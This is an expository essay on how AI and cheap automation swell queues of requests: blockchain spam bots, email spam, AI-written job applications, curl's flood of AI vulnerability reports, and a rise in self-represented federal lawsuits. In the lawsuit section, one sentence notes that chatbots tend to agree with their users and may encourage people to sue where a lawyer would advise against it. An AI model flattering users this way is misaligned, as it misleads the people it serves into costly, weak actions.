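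*Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (2022) shows that when a queue is served in order, the expected delay one request imposes on others grows with the square of its handling time. A report that takes twice as long to read therefore delays other people by more than twice as much.

Even a small elasticity can overload an office that is already busy. With an elasticity of 0.05, the lowest in the energy studies, a hundredfold fall in cost raises the number of actions by only 26%. But an office that was running at 80% of capacity would then receive about 101% of the requests it can handle, and its backlog would keep growing.

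### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that an office takes requests in order and that senders wait as long as necessary, but real offices set priorities. Suppose 50 of the 95 daily requests are urgent and the clerk always drops other work for them. Urgent requests then take an average of 0.02 days and the other 45 take 0.4 days, although the overall average is still 0.2. An extra routine request doesn't delay any urgent ones, so a flood of routine mail delays only people with routine business.

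Many computer systems refuse requests when they are full. This keeps the wait short for accepted requests but leaves the rejected ones unserved. If a rejected program tries again immediately, each refusal creates another request, which makes the overload worse.

Some people also give up waiting, which shortens the queue. If 120 people a day apply to an office that can handle 100, and 20 of them lose patience and leave, the queue settles and the average wait may look tolerable. Waiting-time statistics miss the harm to the 20 who left. Agents could keep these people in the queue by waiting and sending reminders for them. If all 120 stay, the backlog after 50 working days is 1,000 requests, or ten days' work.

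The receiver may also respond by checking less. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a system in which an AI passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. Adding a case to a long queue does at least as much harm as adding one to a short queue, so the best policy is to pass on fewer cases when reviewers are busy. Congestion then leads to more decisions that no person has looked at, while the queue can look normal.

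Bursts of requests, by contrast, make waits longer than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but a campaign can prompt hundreds of people to object in the same week.

### Induced demand

A long wait discourages people from joining a queue, so shortening the wait attracts more of them. Transport economists call the extra traffic that follows a new road *induced demand*.

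In the two-road example, suppose engineers widen the narrow road so that it takes 24 cars instead of 20 to add a minute to the trip. Drivers switch from the broad road until 960 are on the narrow one and the trip again takes 60 minutes, so the widening saves nobody any time. This holds as long as someone still uses the uncongested broad road.

The Downs–Thomson paradox replaces the broad road with public transport. Commuters switch between the car and the train until both take equally long, door to door, so the train's travel time determines the driving time. Widening the road can then make everyone's trip longer, because it draws passengers off the train and the operator may respond by cutting service, which drives away more passengers. If all 1,000 commuters end up on the widened road, the trip takes almost 62 minutes instead of 60.

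Both paradoxes depend on the alternative to the expanded road. McDonald points out that if both roads are congested, expanding one reduces delay unless the demand for travel is infinitely elastic. Even where peak traffic stays as slow as before, expansion shortens the rush hour because more people can travel when they want to.

The evidence suggests that new road capacity fills up, though mostly for a different reason than in the two-road model. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, found that driving in American cities rises in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes, so 10% more lanes lead to about 10% more driving. They traced the increase to residents driving more, commercial traffic and people moving in. Little of it came from drivers switching from other roads, the source in the two-road model. They also found no evidence that providing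 public transport changes the amount of driving, and concluded that neither more roads nor more transit is likely to relieve congestion. City Observatory, a site that campaigns on the issue, reports nearly identical results from Japan and 545 European cities in *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*.

When the elasticity of road use with respect to capacity is one, adding lanes leaves delay about the same, but the road is still useful because it lets people make trips they wanted to make. Whether extra messages, claims and requests are also useful depends on what the senders get from them.

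### Trading bots on cheap blockchains

Automated senders on some blockchains collectively got very little. A blockchain is a shared public ledger, and every computer that fully checks it must process every transaction. Users pay for this processing in units called gas. Base, one of the largest low-fee networks built on the Ethereum blockchain, greatly expanded its capacity after an upgrade in March 2024 made such networks much cheaper to run.

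Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) argues that trading bots absorbed most of the benefit of scaling. When somebody's purchase raises the price of a token on one exchange, a bot can profit by buying the token where it is still cheap and selling it where the price has risen. Low-fee networks hide pending transactions, so bots can't see these opportunities in advance. Instead, they send transactions that check prices on dozens of exchanges and trade only if there is a profit. The bots follow a simple script, so this is evidence about cheap automated action, not about AI agents in particular.

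In one example, a bot made $0.12 from a trade and paid $0.02 in fees. It sent about 350 failed attempts for every success and used about 132 million gas to do what a direct trade can do with 200,000. This is profitable under the entry condition because, at one success in 350, a 12-cent gain justifies any attempt that costs less than about 0.03 cents.

In November 2024, Base processed 15 million gas per second, of which 12 million served users other than these bots. By February 2025 the total had grown by 11 million, while the amount serving other users had hardly changed. Flashbots also found that on several networks the bots used over half of all gas and paid under 10% of fees, although on Base in February they paid 14%. Two operators accounted for more than 80% of the bot traffic on Base.

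Flashbots studied only networks that share one software design, because its tracing tool worked only there. It counted a transaction as spam if it checked prices at least four times and moved no tokens, a rule bots could easily evade. Capacity for ordinary users began to grow again after February, roughly when a boom in speculative tokens faded, so the four months in the headline figure may have been unusually bad. Flashbots is also developing the auction system it recommends as the solution.

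*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, an independent, peer-reviewed study, supports the main finding, though its figures are less stark. It attributes 51% of the gas used on Base in the first quarter of 2025 to arbitrage bots, and 55% on the similar network Optimism. The bots paid 23% and 17% of fees, respectively. These shares are higher than Flashbots reported, partly because the study also counted the bots' successful trades. On a third network, Arbitrum, the bots used only 7% of the gas. Arbitrum had a minimum fee, but it also processed transactions in order of arrival and hadn't raised its capacity, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

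Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, studied Base over a longer period than Flashbots did. They estimate that spam took about half of the capacity added through early 2025, while Flashbots, looking at four months, found that it took almost all of the added capacity. Across 912 days, a 1% higher capacity target was associated with 1.64% more spam. That is a steeper response than the one-for-one relationship on roads, but it is a correlation from a period when the whole market was changing. In the 30 days after capacity was cut in June 2025, spam fell by 34% and other use by 24%.

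Their model explains why bots make so many attempts. Suppose each block of transactions contains $10 of trading profit and bots make *S* attempts at it. Each attempt then earns $10 ÷ (S + 1) on average, and bots keep adding attempts until that amount equals the fee. They make nine attempts at the $10 when the fee is $1, and 999 when it is one cent. Extra capacity lowers the fee and allows more attempts, so bots use a growing share of each increase in capacity. This is like the job contest described earlier, but with no limit on how often each applicant can apply.

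Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that bots will not eventually absorb all growth. The profit available to bots depends on how much ordinary users trade, so when demand and capacity grow together, the bots' share in the model rises at first and then levels off. On Base, the bots' share fell to mostly below 10% between March and June 2026, after the network introduced a minimum fee.

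## Spam, job applications and bug reports: when effort stops being a signal

Email spammers relied on the same arithmetic years before trading bots did. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues took control of part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to lead to a copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempted purchases but took no money. Over 26 days, their part of the network sent about 350 million pharmacy emails. About 10,500 people visited the shop and 28 tried to buy something, or about one buyer for every 12 million emails. Their orders totaled about $2,700.

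In the entry condition, p × b was about $8 per million emails, so sending them was profitable only if it cost less than that. Kanich and colleagues cited a market price of roughly $80 per million for hired delivery. The campaign would have lost money at that price, and they suspected that Storm's operators were running it themselves. Such thin margins explain the appeal of old proposals to make senders pay a tiny fee or do a little computing work for each message.

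Recipients of spam lose far more than senders gain. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. The harm figure depends on guesses about how long people spend on unwanted messages and what their time is worth, but harm would still exceed revenue unless that figure were about 100 times too high.

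Email stayed usable because refusing messages now takes little effort too. Filters judge a message by its contents, the sender's record, and complaints from people who received similar ones. A spam campaign must send millions of copies to make a few sales, which gives filters plenty of examples to learn from. Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails, even before inbox filters sorted them. Google says Gmail now blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

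Language models could make spam filters less effective by wording each copy of a message differently. Wei Hao and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI wrote about half of the spam that the security company Barracuda detected in April 2025. The sample excludes spam that Barracuda missed, so it can't show how much got through. Total volume doesn't seem to have jumped, though. Kaspersky, another security company, reported that spam made up about 47% of the world's email in 2024, compared with 46% in 2023 and around 85% in 2009. One likely reason is that writing was never a spammer's main expense, since the same text could go to millions of recipients.

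### What a costly letter tells an employer

A good cover letter fits only one job, so an applicant has to put in the full effort of writing one each time. That effort is part of what makes the letter informative. Michael Spence made the general argument in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as his example. Employers can't see ability directly, but if a degree is harder to get for less able people, it can identify the able ones even if it teaches nothing useful for the job.

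Suppose a tailored letter raises an applicant's chance of a $500 job by ten percentage points, which is worth $50. A strong applicant, who understands the work, can write one with $30 worth of effort, while a weak applicant would need $80 worth. Only the strong applicant writes one, so the employer can trust the letter. If both needed the same effort, either both would write one or neither would, and the employer couldn't use letters to tell them apart. The signal works only when the benefit is worth more than the strong applicant's effort and less than the weak applicant's.

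If AI cuts the cost of writing a cover letter a hundredfold, from $30 to $0.30 for the strong applicant and from $80 to $0.80 for the weak one, both applicants write one. The employer then learns nothing from the letter, even though it still costs the weak applicant more than twice as much.

Reducing the effort needed to apply also changes who applies. In the earlier example, the number of claims rose from 100 to 1,000 when the cost of filing fell from $50 to $0.50. Suppose the original 100 claimants have an average chance of success of 55% and the 900 new ones 5%. Then 55 claims succeed when filing costs $50, and 100 succeed when it costs $0.50. The success rate falls from 55% to 10%, although no one's case has become weaker.

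The office has also found 45 more valid claims by reading 900 more files. That may be worthwhile if it can read them all. If it has time for only 100 and can't tell in advance which are valid, it will find about 10 valid claims instead of 55, and most people with strong cases will never get a hearing.

Spence's argument doesn't settle how much AI harms screening, because AI may help some people more than others. According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk*, the effect depends on the correlation between people's expertise and how much they gain from AI. Screening gets easier if experts gain most, because the gap between strong and weak applications widens, and harder if novices gain most, because the gap closes.

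### Cover letters on a freelancing site

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the signaling argument on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. Using the company's internal records, they compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their sample included 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

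To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, they had a language model score it on nine questions, such as whether the writer had clearly read the details of the post. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a near-copy of another proposal by the same worker scored zero on them. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. The median before ChatGPT was only 42 seconds.

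Even that much effort was a useful signal to employers. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer sent better-tailored proposals, and this also held when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same worker. Among workers who were hired, those who had spent longer on the application were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149.

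By the spring of 2024, that $26 had fallen to about $15. Tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well, and among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write. Employers seem to have relied more on track records. On the same scale, the value of a one-standard-deviation better reputation score rose from $28 to $46. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no record. They made up 84% of applicants in the later period, up from 71%.

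Employers also received more applications, an average of 63 per job, up from 29. The number of workers in the sample grew by 46% and applications per worker by 23%, so most of the increase came from additional applicants. Easier applications could explain this, but so could a rise in the number of people looking for work, and the comparison can't separate the two. The site's AI tool wrote only 14% of the later applications, though Galdin and Silbert couldn't see who had used ChatGPT elsewhere. Employers considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, so they ignored a larger share.

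Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by modeling the market with data from before ChatGPT, then simulating it without the proposals. In this simulation, the most able fifth of workers get hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tend to have slightly higher costs, so they lose out when workers compete mainly on price. Reputation and other visible characteristics can't replace the lost signal, because they explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

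The simulated financial losses are modest. Wages fall by 5%, and workers lose 4% of their total gains from the market even though they no longer spend any time writing. Employers gain very slightly because lower wages more than offset worse hires, and the market as a whole loses about 1%. The simulation assumes that proposals have become worthless, but real employers in 2024 still paid something for tailoring, so it probably overstates how far hiring had shifted by then. But the 1% loss excludes the time spent reading twice as many applications.

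### Job posts and résumés

Employers can flood job seekers with posts too. In an experiment on another online labor market, Wiles and Horton (2025, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*) offered a random group of employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they didn't hire more people. According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, the AI-written posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which almost cancels the increase in posts (1.19 × 0.85 is about 1.01).

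Wiles and Horton found that the extra posts came from employers who weren't very serious about hiring, some of whom only wanted to see who was available. Before AI, a long and detailed post suggested a serious employer, and applicants responded to it. The AI drafts were more generic and all about the same length, so job seekers wasted time on posts that didn't lead to a hire. Wiles and Horton estimate that job seekers lost six times as much per post as employers saved. Shahidi and colleagues cite the experiment when they warn that applications may flood employers, but the extra posts in the experiment came from employers, not applicants. The drafts were written by GPT-3.5 in 2023. A newer model would presumably write more specific posts, but it wouldn't make employers more serious about hiring.

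Help with writing résumés did not appear to mislead employers in one large experiment. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) studied nearly half a million job seekers, some of whom used software that improved their writing without generating it. Employers hired those who got this help 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and showed no sign of being less satisfied afterwards. If good writing had mainly been a signal of ability, the help should have led employers to hire weaker people and regret it. Wiles and colleagues conclude that clear writing makes it easier for employers to see what an applicant can do.

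These results conflict to some extent. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but not, measurably, for good English and a professional tone. In the résumé experiment, better writing alone helped. One possible explanation is that the two kinds of text serve different purposes. A résumé mostly lists facts, and fixing its errors makes those facts easier to read. A tailored proposal is a sign that the applicant has thought about the particular job, but a machine can now write one for an applicant who hasn't. Some of the 8% may also have come at the expense of job seekers who had no help.

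### curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that the world has about 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else, so its maintainers give reports of security flaws top priority. In April 2019 the project began paying for such reports through HackerOne, a company that runs these "bug bounty" programs. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg, gives the rates as $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. In the early years more than 15% of reports turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. From 2025 the share was below 5%.

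If the top prize is $10,000, a report that takes a dollar's worth of effort is worth sending whenever its chance of winning exceeds 1 in 10,000. Stenberg thinks the top prize explains why so many reporters called their findings critical. In May 2025 one of them submitted an "exploit" that centered on a nonexistent function and included fake output from a debugging tool. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

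*Death by a thousand slops*, a July 2025 post by Stenberg, describes the work that reports created for curl's security team. Each report occupied three or four of the seven members for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The team therefore spends 10 to 80 hours for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 30 to 240 hours when 5% are. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's submissions as "AI slop", but he suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too.

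The project tried to discourage careless reports. It required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects their report, but that doesn't deter somebody who has no reputation to lose. Public ridicule helped a little. Stenberg decided against charging a refundable fee because he thought it hostile for an open project and a burden to administer.

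On January 31, 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. It also left HackerOne and asked people to report flaws through GitHub, which hosts its code. The number of reports fell in February, though Stenberg mentioned in his weekly email of February 12 that some slop had already reached the new inbox. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, and on March 1 the project returned to HackerOne, still without payments.

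Then the reports improved, even as they arrived faster. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the confirmed share was back at about 15% to 16%. In May, he wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that reports were arriving more than once a day, twice as fast as in 2025 and four to five times as fast as in 2024.

The effect of ending the payments is hard to judge because the reporting platform and the AI tools changed within the same few months. The fall in February suggests that money, or the familiar submission form, had attracted some of the junk. But volume later rose well above its old level without payments. HackerOne's figures are also evidence against money as the main cause, since report numbers at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, were flat or fell slightly while curl's rose. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said their project had never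 paid for reports and had still seen them increase by 600%.

### Too many good reports

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that, by October 2026, AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months, and that fabricated reports had practically disappeared. Reports took even less effort to write than before, yet their quality had recovered, which is the opposite of what happened to cover letters.

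The difference is probably that a maintainer can check a good bug report, which comes with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. Building one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work, and Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". A reproducer is still useful when it takes little effort to make, because a maintainer can run it and see whether curl misbehaves. An employer can't test a cover letter this way, and its value depended on the effort of writing it.

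But a reproducer can't show whether a flaw matters. AI tools are still poor at telling a security vulnerability from an ordinary bug, as are many human reporters. In November Anthropic, which scans important open-source code at the maintainers' request, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, or 11%, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year, though the team had also become stricter in the meantime.

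Almost all of these findings were accurate, but few were urgent. Many of the flaws that AI tools find require combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the project still can't just dismiss minor vulnerabilities. If curl declines to register a genuine one in the international catalog of security flaws, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will register it.

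Better reports can make the team's situation worse, as a rough calculation shows. Compared with 2025, twice as many reports arrived in the spring of 2026 and the share that were real tripled, so the team had about six times as many real vulnerabilities to handle. Reading time per real vulnerability fell to about a third. But while the team can close a false report once it recognizes the error, a real one requires a patch, a search for the version that introduced the flaw, and a public advisory. The maintainers must also carry the fixes over to older versions, which took 55 patches for the October release. In the slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg notes that higher-quality reports take more time.

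The slides also quote a calculation by the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security products, so it has an interest in making unfiltered scans look expensive, and few teams would spend half an hour on every finding. But even at three minutes each, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

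At curl, the strain fell on a handful of people. In the spring, Stenberg worked longer hours than ever, and the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he describes the maintainers' relief and reports that no emergency came up. Paying customers still had support during the pause, but no other company signed up for it, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried. He didn't claim that the pause was harmless, since it was too early to know whether attackers had used the time.

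Reports resumed in August. For about a week in October, around ten arrived each day. From October 26, the project asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. In his weekly email of October 24, 2026, Stenberg mentioned a similar rise in AI-assisted code contributions, which led curl to limit each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

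So better AI has replaced the fabricated reports at curl with a larger amount of legitimate work. Users benefit from that work. In his weekly email of September 18, 2026, Stenberg counted 45 vulnerabilities published so far that year. Another 24 followed in October, and 19 more were awaiting release in early December. That makes 88 in a year, about as many as the 87 that the bounty program confirmed in almost seven years. Most were minor, but Anthropic also found one of high severity, a level the project hadn't seen between October 2023 and at least May 2026.

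AI has also begun to help on the receiving side. Publishing the minor reports gave newcomers an obvious place to start, and many of them use AI to write fixes. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of November 21, 2026, that curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year. As a result, he spends more of his time reviewing their work, so some of the load has moved from assessing reports to assessing fixes.

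Stenberg expects the wave to slow eventually, which is plausible because a program has a limited number of serious flaws. Trivial flaws may take much longer to run out, since curl's options combine in an almost unlimited number of ways. On December 5, four days before a release, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that Anthropic's scanner had sent another 25 findings, all of low severity. The team put them off until after the release.

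## Lawsuits and filings with government

Unlike the curl project, which could close its inbox for a month, courts have to accept lawsuits and most government offices have to answer the people who write to them. American federal courts are the best-documented example because they publish records of civil cases going back decades.

Anyone may sue in federal court without a lawyer, a right that dates from 1789, but few people used to manage it. The complaint, the document that opens a case, has to show that a federal court may hear the dispute and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. Filing costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts. For about twenty years, roughly 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, had a self-represented party.

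*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) tracked that share across more than 4.5 million cases, excluding prisoners and organized mass litigation, such as suits over a defective product. The federal fiscal year ends in September, so all but the first two months of fiscal 2023 came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
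|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court. Cases with only a self-represented plaintiff averaged 19,705 a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

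Assuming AI caused the whole rise in the table, the price elasticity was about 0.84 if AI halved the full cost of suing without a lawyer, and about 0.25 if it cut that cost by 90%. The $405 filing fee makes a 90% cut unlikely for people who have to pay it.

Some of the new plaintiffs may be people who would once have hired a lawyer. Using similar records, Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases in an average quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, while cases with lawyers fell by 1,017. Even if that whole decline came from people dropping their lawyers, it would explain less than half of the growth, and in one large category the decline began before ChatGPT. Lawyers could have replaced some of the clients they lost with new ones, which would hide some switching, but most of the extra suits are probably ones that nobody would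 have filed before.

### Which kinds of case grew

AI should matter most where writing the complaint is most of the work. To test this, Shah and Levy ranked 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before AI, then split the list into halves with about the same number of cases. The half they call "simple" includes civil rights (51% of cases had a self-represented party), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The "complex" half includes insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). Federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for case types that make up 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones. After 2022, the self-represented share rose steeply in the simple half and barely moved in the complex half.

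Their model explains this by counting the people near a tipping point. People hire a lawyer when the lawyer is worth more to them than the price, *p*. AI lowers what a lawyer is worth by some amount *a*, because people can do more of the work themselves. The share who go without a lawyer then rises by about

a × f(p)

where f(p) measures how many people valued a lawyer at close to the price. If hardly anyone with a patent case was near that point, even a large *a* changes little.

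The contrast between the simple and complex halves is weaker in the number of cases than in shares. The number of self-represented cases per court can be calculated from Shah and Levy's figures by dividing the docket entries those cases produced in each court by the entries per case. By the second quarter of 2025, it was up by about 88% in the simple half and about 80% in the complex half. The complex half started from a small base, so its extra cases barely raised the self-represented share. The nearly equal growth rates fit poorly with an explanation that depends on AI being little help in complex cases. They fit better with something that affected most kinds of plaintiff, which could be a general-purpose tool or a general hardship.

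The differences are clearer in Cohen-Sasson's categories, which group cases by subject. The self-represented share of plaintiffs rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases and from 11% to nearly 20% in "other statutory" cases, which include consumer credit. It hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell by two to four percentage points in Social Security and immigration cases.

### More paperwork, similar outcomes

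In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearings) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases must have risen by about 87%. Most of the increase therefore came from more cases, and the rest from more entries per case. These figures come from the 54 of 94 federal districts that publish complete docket data.

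Cases with lawyers also produced more entries, rising from 18.2 to 22.5 per case in the first 180 days, and they far outnumber self-represented cases. Suppose a court used to receive 100 cases, 11 of them self-represented. In their first 180 days, those 11 produced about 190 entries, and the 89 with lawyers produced about 1,620. If self-represented cases increase to 21 and the others stay at 89, the totals become roughly 490 and 2,000, with cases with lawyers producing more than half of the extra entries. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI as well, though they didn't test this directly. A count of entries may understate the work in self-represented cases, because judges must read those filings generously and look past technical defects.

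So far the extra load hasn't noticeably slowed the courts. About the same share of self-represented cases finish within 180 days as in 2015–2019. Courts may have had spare capacity, or judges and clerks may now spend less time on each filing. Shah and Levy's data don't show which explanation is right. A backlog of longer cases would also take years to appear.

Outcomes of self-represented cases have changed little. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. The share settled rose from roughly 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. The number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. The extra cases produced roughly one settlement for every 2.5 dismissals, slightly better than the earlier one for every three.

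This is surprising because the entry condition implies that easier filing will attract weaker claims. One possible explanation is that the old barrier mostly kept out people who couldn't write a complaint, and their cases may be as good as anyone else's. But a settlement doesn't prove a claim was sound, because defendants sometimes settle to avoid legal fees. The figures also leave out cases that lasted more than 180 days.

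### How AI-flagged complaints fare

Cohen-Sasson's study examines 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers in the two categories with the sharpest growth. It scores each complaint on three traits that are common in AI text: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Complaints above a fixed score count as AI-flagged. Some complaints passed that score before ChatGPT existed, so the increase in the flagged share is more useful than the share itself. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote in their own format and by 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for free text.

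The table compares freely written complaints from after ChatGPT's release. The outcomes cover only cases that have ended.

| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Plaintiff had a fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant's answer | 47.8% | 39.0% |
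| Plaintiff won, where a court gave judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The differences in fee waivers and wins could easily be due to chance. Only 47 of the flagged cases reached a clear judgment, so their win rate is based on about three wins. The difference in dismissals is more reliable and is consistent with Shah and Levy's stable totals. If a fifth of complaints were AI-flagged, a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only 1.5 points.

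More flagged complaints come from first-time plaintiffs, which counts against a few serial litigants causing the surge. "First-time" here means only that the plaintiff's name had not appeared in these two categories since fiscal 2018.

Cohen-Sasson offers several reasons polished complaints might do worse. To survive, a complaint needs specific facts about what happened to the plaintiff, and a language model supplies legal phrasing and citations more easily than those facts. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they may encourage someone to sue when a lawyer would have advised against it. The study can't separate these effects, and the flagged plaintiffs might have done just as badly without AI.

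Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* (2026) describes one plaintiff whom AI may have hurt and another whom it has helped so far. A defense lawyer says the first filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped write. The court struck most of them and dismissed the case, though he believes she would have recovered something if she had hired a lawyer. The second, Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before using AI to sue four universities that had rejected his son. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Without AI he would probably have given up, and it is too early to know whether his claims have merit.

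Extra citations also make a complaint slower to check. At the rates in the table, a 5,000-word complaint would contain about 30 citations instead of 22, and somebody has to check that each one exists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year despite better models and court sanctions. They also tested whether AI could do the checking by inserting errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, caught 84% of the errors, but its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its alarms were false. Newer models would presumably do better. Liu and colleagues also note that many court decisions are available only in commercial databases, an obstacle that better models won't remove.

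### What AI detectors can establish

Court records don't show who used AI, so researchers have to infer it from the text. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The 2026 figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

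The detector flagged few complaints from before 2023, so it rarely mistakes a human complaint for AI text at the setting used. This low count does not show how much AI text the detector misses. The sample also came from a public archive that depends on volunteers' uploads and contains relatively few self-represented cases, so the 18% figure mostly reflects lawyers' writing.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) summarizes *Detection Objection*, a November 2026 study of complaints from four state courts. Depending on its settings, one AI-text detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California. Legal writing repeats standard phrases and uses a narrow vocabulary, which gives a detector less information.

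The Stanford researchers therefore needed legal documents that AI had certainly helped write, and they found them in a public database of filings in which judges had identified invented citations. They combined these with a set of comparison filings, then estimated how many new complaints resembled the invented-citation filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a detector flags 85% of the known AI filings and 5% of the old human ones. If it flags 33% of this year's complaints, and a share *s* of them involved AI, then 0.85s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.33, so *s* is 35%. A looser setting would flag more of everything, including the old human complaints, and the calculation would correct for that.

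By this method, the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt collection. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), a local report, adds that among self-represented people in Santa Clara the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, when it was about a third for lawyers. The estimates are probably low, because careful AI users' text would look less like that of people who let invented citations through.

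Even a perfect detector of AI-written complaints wouldn't show how many suits AI caused. If 72% of self-represented people use AI to write complaints, all of them might have sued without it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, a research body, told Law360 Pulse that no one has been able to show whether AI is causing lawsuits that otherwise wouldn't have come to court.

The text of the complaints also gives a rough check on how much of the surge AI could explain. In Cohen-Sasson's data, about 35% of the cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs since ChatGPT are in excess of the earlier quarterly average, but the flagged share rose by at most 14 points. So AI use can't account for the whole surge unless the measure misses most of it. The Santa Clara figures suggest that it may miss a lot. Any text-based measure would also miss people who ask a chatbot whether they have a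 case and then write the complaint themselves.

### Other explanations for the rise

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy claim more than their data can support. Shah and Levy are mostly careful about causation. They say they don't identify a causal effect, because everyone got access to the same AI models at once and only the years before AI can serve as a comparison. But their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven", which implies causation.

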